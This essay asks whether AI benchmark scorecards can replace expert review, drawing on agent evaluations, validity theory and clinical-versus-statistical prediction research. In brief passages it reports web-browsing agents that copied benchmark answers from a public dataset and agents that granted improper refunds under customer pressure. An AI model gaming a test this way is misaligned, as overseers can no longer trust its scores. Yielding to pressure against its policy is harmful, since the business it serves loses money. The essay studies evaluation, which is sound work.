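# Whether benchmark scorecards can replace expert judgement about AI systems

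## What a benchmark scorecard is and what expert review adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring an AI system's answers or actions. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and they publish the results when they release a new model. A scorecard is a short summary of these results, such as a table, grade, index or ranking, for overseers who will not see the individual runs. An overseer is anyone responsible for supervising an AI system or making decisions about it, such as a safety board, regulator, corporate buyer or manager.

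The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and to help set accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The review also distinguishes between two kinds of evaluation. In a quantitative benchmark, people choose the tasks, data and metric, but the test runs without them. In a qualitative evaluation, people take part in the testing itself, as judges or as attackers trying to make the system misbehave.

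Expert judgement is a conclusion about a system that someone with relevant skill reaches by weighing varied evidence without a fixed formula. Mechanical prediction, its opposite, combines evidence by a fixed rule, so the same inputs always give the same conclusion. The dispute is over whether scorecards can replace experts, and whether overseers who rely on scorecards end up understanding less about the systems they oversee.

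### From one run to a release decision

τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, simulates customer service at an airline. It tests an AI agent, a language model that can call software tools and act over many steps. A second model plays the customer, and the agent has to hold a conversation, look things up in a database, change bookings and follow a written policy.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a run of this kind into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are what the agent has before it acts: the task, policy, tools and system settings. Execution is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result until it finishes or hits a limit. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. The transcript is the full record of all three, and log analysis is the systematic study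 of transcripts to find out how and why a result occurred. The harness, the software that runs the model and supplies its tools, memory and budget, normally records the transcript, which can be thousands of steps long.

A scorecard first loses information at the grader, the test, rule, person or model that turns an output into a score. On most agent benchmarks, the grader records only a pass or fail, not how the agent reached the result. A coding agent that copied a bug fix from a later version of the project gets the same pass as one that understood the bug. A small syntax error and the deletion of a whole branch of the code both count as a fail.

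Averaging then turns a hundred passes and fails into one percentage, so the reader can no longer tell which tasks the agent failed or whether it fails the same ones every time. Some benchmarks keep part of this information. Evaluators usually report τ-Bench results as pass^k, the estimated share of tasks on which the agent would succeed in all of k independent attempts. Two agents with the same 90% average can differ on this measure. An agent that always passes 90% of tasks and never passes the rest has a pass^5 of 90%, while one with a 90% chance on every task has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

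A composite grade then merges several averages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compute twelve metrics and group them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score is the plain mean of the first three:

R = ⅓ (R_consistency + R_robustness + R_predictability)

In a mean, a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same mean as one that scores 0.7 on all three dimensions, but the first may be unusable in any job where its weak dimension matters.

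In the last step, a threshold or a comparison with a rival turns the grade into a yes-or-no decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on the validity of machine-learning benchmarks, writes this step as a rule d(s), where s stands for the scores. Anything missing from s therefore cannot affect the decision. This step discards the margin by which a system passed, and usually also the budget the harness allowed it.

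### Two agents with the same score

A benchmark score can leave out how much a system's failures cost. In an invented example, two customer-service agents each attempt the same 100 tasks and pass 90. Agent A leaves the other ten requests unanswered, at a cost of $5 each. Agent B has eight failures that cost $5 each and two in which it pays out a wrong refund of $2,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
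| Tasks passed | 90 | 90 |
| Failures costing $5 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong refunds of $2,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost of failures | $50 | $4,040 |

On the scorecard the agents tie at 90%. In money, B's failures cost about eighty times as much as A's.

Adding a safety metric separates agents A and B only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues define safety as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a judge rates each $5 failure as low and each wrong refund as high, agent A scores 0.975 and agent B 0.960. The gap is small because the scale counts a high-severity failure as four times a low one, whereas the dollar amounts differ by a factor of 400. If safety were averaged into the composite as a fourth equal part, the gap would shrink to less than 0.004. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the composite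 for a related reason, which is that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. They instead treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

A benchmark could still separate the two agents if it weighted each failure by its dollar cost, but its designers would have had to know in advance that refunds were the failure to price. A better formula also wouldn't make up for too little evidence. If the 100 tasks are a random sample, two wrong refunds are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% (a 95% interval), so the expected loss from refunds alone could be anywhere from roughly $500 to $14,000 per hundred requests.

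Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 τ-Bench Airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy, and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The sample was small and a language model did the labelling, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. Still, a buyer comparing the two models on pass^5 alone would not have seen this difference.

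### What a reviewer does with the same runs

Suppose, in the same invented example, that a reviewer reads the transcripts of agent B's two wrong refunds. In both, the agent first refused, then paid when the customer told a sad story and asked again. Once customers learn that persistence works, more of them will try it, and the 2% rate from the test will be too low. Suppose instead that both refunds happened because a database field listed cents where the agent expected dollars. An engineer could fix that in an afternoon. The score and the loss are the same in both cases, but a sensible overseer would respond to them differently.

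To get this far, the reviewer has to compare the case with work they already know. Someone who has run a refunds desk notices that a $2,000 payment should have been referred to a supervisor, even if the policy document doesn't mention it. Part of this skill may be tacit knowledge, which people use but have not stated as rules, and perhaps cannot fully state. The reviewer also revises the explanation as more transcripts come in, which researchers call sensemaking.

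Expert reviewers can also notice requirements that no test checks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined a task from APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, that asks for a script to upload a local file of user records to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. The researchers wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added a check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file, the bad scripts failed and the correct one still passed. Across the 25 public tasks of the same type, they found 13 where altered source data could pass the tests. They did not establish how often agents had actually submitted wrong data.

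Hua and colleagues limit this kind of criticism by distinguishing evaluation gaps from scope boundaries. An evaluation gap occurs when the grader ignores a requirement stated in the task or in the benchmark's own claim, and it calls for a new check or a narrower claim. A scope boundary occurs when the omitted requirement comes only from the wider job, such as the sign-off and archiving that would follow a risk assessment in a real grants office. The benchmark is still sound for its own purpose, but readers should not treat its score as evidence about those wider requirements.

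Expert review also catches errors that count against a system unfairly. In the τ-Bench study, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones, since either pattern suggests a fault in the test. They had language models read the transcripts against a rubric (written criteria for judging an output or a transcript) and then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, average pass^5 across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies a pass^5 of under 2% on the faulty half, so most of the failures in the published figure came from faults in the benchmark. The hand-checking was open to dispute, since a team at Amazon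 that checked the same 50 tasks reached the same verdict on 41 of them.

### Validity: the score and the conclusion

Measurement theory places the problem in such cases in how people interpret and use the scores, not in τ-Bench or APEX-SWE itself. Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that shaped modern educational testing, that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". The meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it need to be valid. For example, agent B's result may justify concluding that it completes about 90% of tasks like these, but it doesn't justify concluding that the agent is safe to put in charge of refunds.

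Messick named two ways such conclusions go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow for what it is supposed to measure, as when pass rates are used to measure good customer service without accounting for the consequences of errors. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to what is being measured affects the score. It can make the test harder, as the faulty airline tasks did, or easier. Kirgis and colleagues report a case of the latter, in which web-browsing agents found a benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers. Messick also used "score" broadly to mean any summary of observed behaviour, including ratings and clinical appraisals. By that definition, an expert's verdict needs supporting evidence just as a percentage does.

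The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which evaluators state the steps that lead from an observation to a decision, then look for evidence for each, especially the weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to his framework for medical educators, lists four steps. For agent B, the first step, scoring, is to check whether the grader marked the 100 runs correctly. The second, generalisation, is to check whether the agent would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind, and the third, extrapolation, is to check whether it would do as well with real customers. The fourth, implications, is to decide whether the airline should deploy the agent, given the answers to the first three.

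For AI agents, Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar chain of inferences, from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from capability to safe and reliable deployment. The first inference fails when agents take shortcuts or the tasks are faulty. The second fails when the real setting differs from the test in tools, time limits or customers. The third fails when a capable agent does something harmful while carrying out its task. Even the first inference needs an argument, because, as Jo and Wilson (2025) observe in *Position*, treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means.

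Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each be well supported without combining into a single well-supported inference. A developer might show that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text. A law firm might show that its lawyers catch most errors when they check memos from a product built on that model. Both studies can be right without the first establishing anything the second relies on, because they concern different systems, tasks and outcomes. Calling both "legal work" makes these differences easy to miss. Reynolds cites a real case in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

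### Three questions and three positions

Arguments about scorecards often merge three questions. One is whether systems with higher scores later do better at what the overseer cares about. For the two invented agents, a score of 90% may predict very well how many requests each will complete but be useless for predicting what each will cost.

Another question is whether scores inform their reader. An overseer who understands a system can describe how it fails, under what conditions, and what would make the failures more frequent. The reader can learn none of this from a score, even one that predicts accurately. Conversely, a board may learn a great deal from a reviewer's account of two vivid transcripts but get the wrong idea of how common such cases are.

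Accountability is a separate matter, which depends on whether an outsider can repeat the calculation, contest it, and find out who is responsible for the decision that followed. A published rule and threshold make the arithmetic easy to check, but if the developer keeps the transcripts private, outsiders cannot tell whether the passes were genuine. An expert's opinion can be traced to a named person, but there is often no procedure that someone else could rerun.

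Some people would let scores decide, arguing that a fixed rule applied to good benchmarks gives better and more consistent decisions than experts do, so overseers should follow it even when an expert objects. Others distrust uninterpreted scores and argue that a number can't justify a decision until someone has examined the behaviour behind it and explained what caused it. A third group would use scores as one input, leaving the decision to people who weigh them together with transcripts, incidents and knowledge of where the system is used, and who must give reasons when they depart from the scores.

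## The case for letting scores decide

The case rests on a comparison that psychologists have repeated for almost a century, between experts' forecasts about people and those of a simple formula or table. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study Meehl reviewed. The experts always had the data that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

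In a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each case, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists judged the same cases. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, Sarbin had college counsellors predict the grades of new students. His equation used only an aptitude test and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

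Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the later research on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an early summary of the same data, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured mechanical prediction, 64 were roughly even and 8, or about 6%, favoured the clinicians. They counted a study as favouring one method if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, so they didn't reveal a kind of problem on which clinicians reliably do better. The clinicians' training and experience made almost no difference.

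Many of these results are ties. Defenders of formulas count a tie as support for their view because a formula is usually cheaper, and because in most of the studies the clinicians had extra information that should have given them an advantage.

### Why a fixed rule wins

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can beat expert judges even when no statistician has tuned its weights. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Dawes put each student's entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings. The committee's figure came from only 23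 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other comparisons that Dawes reported.

A common scale matters because exam scores in the hundreds would swamp grades between 3.0 and 4.0 if someone added the two. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did worse than properly weighted formulas.

In an invented example, five customer-service agents take two tests, each marked out of 10, and customers later rate each agent out of 20. The judge forecasts these ratings by giving the two tests equal weight, as the sum does, but passing impressions add an error of up to three points to each forecast. The judge marks agent P down at the end of a long day and marks agent R up because one of its replies was charming.

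| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal-weight sum | Judge's forecast | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Q | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| R | 7 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| S | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| T | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The judge's shifts cancel out across the five agents, so the judge is neither harsh nor lenient overall. But the judge's forecasts miss the later rating by 2.2 points on average, while the sum misses by 1.0. The sum puts one of the ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. The judge puts three in the wrong order, partly because it ranked R first and R finished third.

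The same point holds in general. Take two uncorrelated cues, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and let the outcome be x₁ + x₂ plus luck with variance 2. The correlations with the outcome are then:

- equal-weight sum: 2 / √(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71
- a consistent judge who counts one cue double: 3 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67
- a judge with the right weights and random error of variance 2: 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.50

Poor weights reduce this judge's accuracy very little, while inconsistency reduces it a lot. Dawes calls the first effect a "flat maximum", meaning that weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same predictions.

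Goldberg's study of 29 clinical psychologists shows that inconsistency makes real judgements less accurate. The psychologists read personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, and in 26 of the 29 cases the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The model was based only on the psychologist's own judgements, but it applied the same weights every time. Dawes later found that models with random weights did about as well as these fitted models, as long as each cue pointed in the right direction. So the psychologists' particular weights seem to have added little beyond the direction of each cue.

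A vivid detail also can't affect a formula's result unless someone has decided in advance that the detail matters. Dawes observes that people remember the one student with a modest test score who went on to earn a doctorate, and that one such story often sways them more than statistics on many students.

Dawes uses the results for individual judges to answer the objection that these studies used the wrong experts. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the equal-weight model, and none beat the model with fitted weights. In a study of bankruptcy forecasts, 43 loan officers each saw five financial ratios for 60 firms and on average classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only 9 of the officers did better. An expert who claims to be an exception could prove it by keeping a record of forecasts.

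### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the objection that people now cite most often against formulas. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a large share of cases.

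Grove and Meehl reply that an expert can beat a formula only by being right more often when the two disagree, since they are equally accurate when they agree. If they disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the expert is right in 12 of those, the expert wins by 12 to 8. The comparative studies rarely find this, so experts must be seeing false exceptions to the formula about as often as real ones, or more often. Their overrides did more harm than good in the studies the formula won, and about as much harm as good in the studies that were tied.

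The cast is a special case because anyone can see it and it almost certainly rules out a trip to the cinema. A parole board that feels a prisoner has changed can't be sure that he has, or how the change would affect what he does next. The same distinction applies to AI systems. A transcript that shows an agent copying its answers from a public dataset is close to a broken leg, because the copying is plain to see and the score clearly doesn't measure what it seems to. A reviewer's sense that an agent "seems evasive" is more like the parole board's feeling.

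Grove and Meehl concede that the arithmetic doesn't rule out useful overrides. Most disagreements may come from an expert's inconsistent weighting rather than a special fact, but these could hide a smaller set in which overriding does help. They knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised setting a high threshold for overrides instead of banning them.

### When intuition deserves trust

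Some experts do have remarkable intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were good, set out to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough that the available cues have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and unambiguous feedback, to learn those cues.

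Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Careful interviews identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as in a story Kahneman and Klein retell about an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

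An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about them.

People who judge whether an AI system is ready for release rarely have good conditions for learning to judge well. Each person sees few releases, the consequences may take months to appear or may stay private, and the next system may fail in different ways. Defenders of scores can therefore argue that reviewers should show a record of correct forecasts before their intuition outweighs a score.

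Kahneman and Klein also explain why formulas have the greatest advantage over experts when cues are either weak or very strong. When cues are weak, a formula can detect small regularities that people miss and apply them every time, so it may still be wrong often, but less often than the expert. People also make occasional mistakes through inattention even when cues are very strong, and a formula avoids these.

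### Public rules and outside challenge

The case for scores rests on trust as well as accuracy. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often adopt numerical rules because outsiders don't trust their discretion. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers. Railways, power companies and rival agencies opposed its dams and flood defences, and under that pressure its cost-benefit analysis became more formal and uniform. On Porter's account, a public rule protects a decision from suspicion of favouritism and gives opponents something definite to attack. They can argue that a benefit is overestimated or a cost is missing, whereas an official's overall impression is harder to dispute.

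In 1970 Dawes proposed that the University of Oregon's fellowship committee use a point system, based on stated measures of merit and need, to divide funding cuts among departments. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had found that cutting fellowships by intuition was politically and ethically impossible.

A rule can also separate a dispute about values from a dispute about facts. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil-liberties and minority groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those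 three measures without deciding how much each measure should count. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

A published threshold could help an AI developer or regulator in the same way. A company whose system fails can check the calculation and ask whether a rival faced the same test, and a safety board finds it harder to make a quiet exception for a product that its colleagues want to ship. Dawes adds that exceptions harm other people. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent rejects a higher-scoring one, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

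A scoring rule can be wrong even when it applies equally to every system. The tests may be unsuitable, and whoever chooses the tests and weights can build a preference into them. But when the rule is public, outsiders can see those choices and object before anyone knows which system will benefit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best current example of mechanical combination in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. A plain average would be misleading, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on hard ones would look weak.

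The index relies on a latent-trait model, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability nobody can observe directly from results on tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the version behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

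C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores match the observed ones as closely as possible. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so Epoch fixes them by convention.

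Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. Model M takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which gives it a capability of about 2. Model N takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which gives it a capability of 3. M has a much higher raw score, but the latent-trait model ranks N higher because results from other systems that took both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other.

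The fitted model also makes predictions that anyone can check. In this example, N should score about 95% on the easy benchmark and M about 27% on the hard one. The fitted model also shows when a benchmark has stopped being useful. Two AI models with capabilities of 5 and 6 would both score above 99% on the easy benchmark, so their scores would barely differ and the index would have to rely on harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues use the common scale to measure how fast AI capabilities are improving, even though no single benchmark covers the whole period.

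The index has the properties that defenders of scores want. The same data and settings give the same ranking, a reviewer's mood doesn't affect it, and a critic can remove a benchmark and refit the model to see what changes.

One objection is that a single score can mix several abilities, a point that BenchMIRT (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, brings to AI benchmarks. Multidimensional latent-trait models give each system several abilities and let each benchmark draw on them to different degrees. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes:

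score(m, b) = σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 − d_b)

Suppose one model has a coding ability of 3 and a conversation ability of 1, and another has the reverse. The two models get the same scores on benchmarks that draw equally on both abilities, so a one-number index based on those benchmarks ranks them as equals. But on a customer-service benchmark that draws only on conversation, with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 2, the first model would score about 27% and the second about 73%. Likewise, if most of the tests in an index involve coding, its "general" capability score largely measures coding ability.

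If the abilities nearly always rise together from one system to the next, a single score loses little information. Otherwise, an airline could use the conversation score and still follow a fixed rule. The objection therefore counts against using one index for every purpose, but it does little to weaken the case for mechanical rules.

### Where the analogy breaks down

In the classic studies, formulas and experts predicted agreed, recorded outcomes, such as a student's grades, a parole violation or a firm's bankruptcy, so researchers could check both against what happened. The Epoch index predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Its success shows that the scores are correlated, but not that a higher score means fewer harmful incidents or better work for customers. Kahneman and Klein list a reliable, measurable outcome among the conditions for replacing judgement with an algorithm.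 They also require a trustworthy list of variables, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Decisions about releasing AI systems do not easily meet several of these conditions, since both the systems and their uses change quickly.

Dawes argues that adding up scores can help even when the outcome that matters can't yet be measured. A graduate school may care most about a student's eventual fulfilment in the profession, which it couldn't measure for at least 20 years. It can still combine test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, because better results on each probably predict more fulfilment. But this works only if people know whether a higher score on each measure is a good or bad sign. In AI, a high score on a hacking benchmark may mean that a model is more useful to a security team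 and also more dangerous to release, so the overseer has to decide what the score is for before combining it with others.

Dawes also defended his results as a way to choose the best candidates from a group. Buyers comparing AI products make that kind of choice, but a safety board often has to decide whether a single system is safe enough, and even the best one available may not be. The board also has to weigh how much harm different errors would do. Critics of Dawes complained that his correlations ignored such harms, and he replied that they had not specified any. When an AI agent pays out wrong refunds, the losses can be stated in dollars.

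The inputs differ too. In the classic studies, people with relevant knowledge had usually chosen which facts to record, and sometimes experts had recorded them case by case. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had coded did. The formula replaced the doctors' final judgement but still depended on their reading of the tissue. An AI index built from pass rates often includes no expert reading of what the system did, and a pass can come from a script that uploads made-up users. A fixed rule that combines what experts have coded from the transcripts would be closer to the biopsy study.

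## The case that scores leave out what overseers need

The doctors in the biopsy study could list the features they saw in the tissue, and a formula could then use that list. People who distrust uninterpreted scores argue that experts often can't make such a list, or can make one only by leaving out what matters most. Their case draws on philosophy and histories of public administration, most of which have little to do with AI.

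### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His examples were everyday skills, such as a cyclist keeping their balance or a swimmer staying afloat without being able to say how. The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) points out that this defines the tacit only by what it is not, so what counts as tacit depends on what counts as telling. An expert who can point to examples can convey much more than one who must write down rules.

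In Polanyi's explanation, people rely on details to attend to something else, which gives the details their meaning, as a reader relies on letters to attend to what a sentence means. They may not know which details they are relying on, and Polanyi argues that focusing wholly on one detail destroys its meaning. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up the same booking twice, changes its wording and then answers unusually fast, and an evaluator senses from this that it is guessing. None of these signs is suspicious alone. A scorecard that counted repeated lookups would record one of the signs but not what it meant in that conversation.

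The biopsy study suggests a limit to this argument, because the doctors' overall impression was less useful than the separate features. Experts can be skilled at combining details mentally, but they can also introduce errors when they do so.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down, and AI evaluators use all three.

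Relational tacit knowledge stays unstated for social reasons. Someone keeps it secret, assumes everyone knows it, or has never been asked about it. An evaluator might know that one test environment drops its connection when an agent sends requests too quickly, which makes fast agents look as if they gave up. The evaluator could explain this in one sentence in the documentation.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Engineers can write down the physics of balancing a bicycle, but nobody learns to ride by following the equations. Evaluators use this kind less than other kinds of tacit knowledge, though it probably helps someone who scrolls through thousands of steps and stops at an unusual one. Software might learn to flag the same step, even if the evaluator can't explain why they stopped there.

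Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group and taking part in what it does. Cycling in traffic requires it, because the rider must know how local drivers signal and give way. An evaluator needs it to judge whether an agent's reply to a bereaved passenger is kind or manipulative, since that depends on what passengers and airline staff find acceptable. Someone could write down today's conventions, but people keep changing them and applying them to new cases. Collins thought this was the only kind of tacit knowledge that could not, in principle, be made explicit.

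### Justifying expert decisions to outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, examines what happens when experts have to justify their actions to non-experts. Some of their reasons are explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's objection that a researcher tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Other reasons are tacit, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. The demand for justification pushes experts towards reasons outsiders can follow. Lack of time has the same effect as lack of training. A scientist who becomes a chief executive could follow the research department's reasoning but is too busy.

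Nguyen describes three responses to this pressure. Two of his examples involve the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding body that members of Congress suspected of favouritism. They complained that plays it had funded sold few tickets. They couldn't tell a sincere judgement of artistic merit from a favour to a friend, but they could read box-office figures. The table's right-hand column adds an invented example of an AI reviewer who answers to a board that looks only at scores.

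| Response | Nguyen's example | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A doctor acts on trained instinct, then records a reason that fits the official criteria | Distrusts an agent because of its transcripts, but blames a small dip in its score |
| Limitation | The arts funder considers only plays that should sell reasonably well, then chooses on merit | Objects to an agent only when its scores give grounds for objecting |
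| Guidance | The arts funder chooses plays for their likely ticket sales | Stops reading transcripts and looks only at the score |

Deception is harder when outsiders can check the facts themselves, as Congress could with ticket sales. Guidance is the most harmful because it leads the experts to stop using their expertise.

Nguyen sees a loss in Porter's history of the Army Corps of Engineers, which defenders of public rules also cite. The Corps worked for more than a century without cost-benefit analysis and weighed several kinds of value against each other in words. Once it relied on the analysis, it tended to neglect values it couldn't express in money.

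A public measure does little harm where anyone can recognise success. Nguyen calls such an outcome a litmus test, such as a bridge that doesn't fall down. But outsiders may pick the wrong test. For years the website Charity Navigator ranked charities largely by how little they spent on overheads, which seemed sensible to donors but pushed charities to employ too few people. The US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty had fewer traffickers to convict, so it appeared to be failing.

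Anyone can see whether a script runs, but a script that runs can still fail at its task. The bad scripts that Hua and colleagues wrote for APEX-SWE all ran, and only someone who knew what the upload was for could see that they had failed.

### What data loses when it travels

In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nguyen gives a general reason for such failures. Data has to make sense to people who share no background, so those who collect it have to remove whatever only insiders would understand. Nguyen gives each student essay both a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can draw on hours of shared discussion and be tailored to the student, discussing prose with a future journalist or practical ethics with a future nurse. A dean can't average such comments, whereas grades are easy to share and average because they omit this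 detail.

A better grade would therefore not solve the problem, because any measure that can be averaged across strangers loses context. Nguyen gives another example from the history of land measurement. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to support an average family, and to measure it an assessor had to know the soil, the fish, the deer and the effects of drought. Centralised bureaucracies switched to acres, which officials anywhere can compare, but they can't work out from the number of acres how many families the land could feed.

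Categories lose information too. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use for mortality statistics, has separate codes for falls from a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode, but groups falls from trees, haystacks and embankments as "other fall". Its designers paid more attention to accidents in cities than in the countryside. A benchmark could have the same defect if its designers distinguished six kinds of formatting error but counted every harmful action as a "policy violation". A space for notes rarely fixes this, because nobody can add up the notes, and the summaries that reach senior decision-makers leave most of them out.

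Nguyen also distinguishes repeatable procedures from accurate ones. A legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol gives about the same result whoever holds the breathalyser, although some people are unfit to drive below the limit and others can drive safely above it. Nguyen cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues, like Kahneman and Klein, that explicit rules work well only when circumstances don't change much.

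### When the measure becomes the goal

The arguments so far assume that overseers still want what the score stands for. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how they can come to want the score itself. Value capture happens when a person or group adopts a ready-made expression of a value, without adapting it, and lets it dominate their decisions.

Nguyen's main example is the ranking of law schools by *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking existed, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to poor communities, and applicants had to work out which they wanted. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the highest-ranked school that would take them. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the ranking. The schools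 may only have been responding to incentives, but Nguyen thinks many of the students had changed what they valued.

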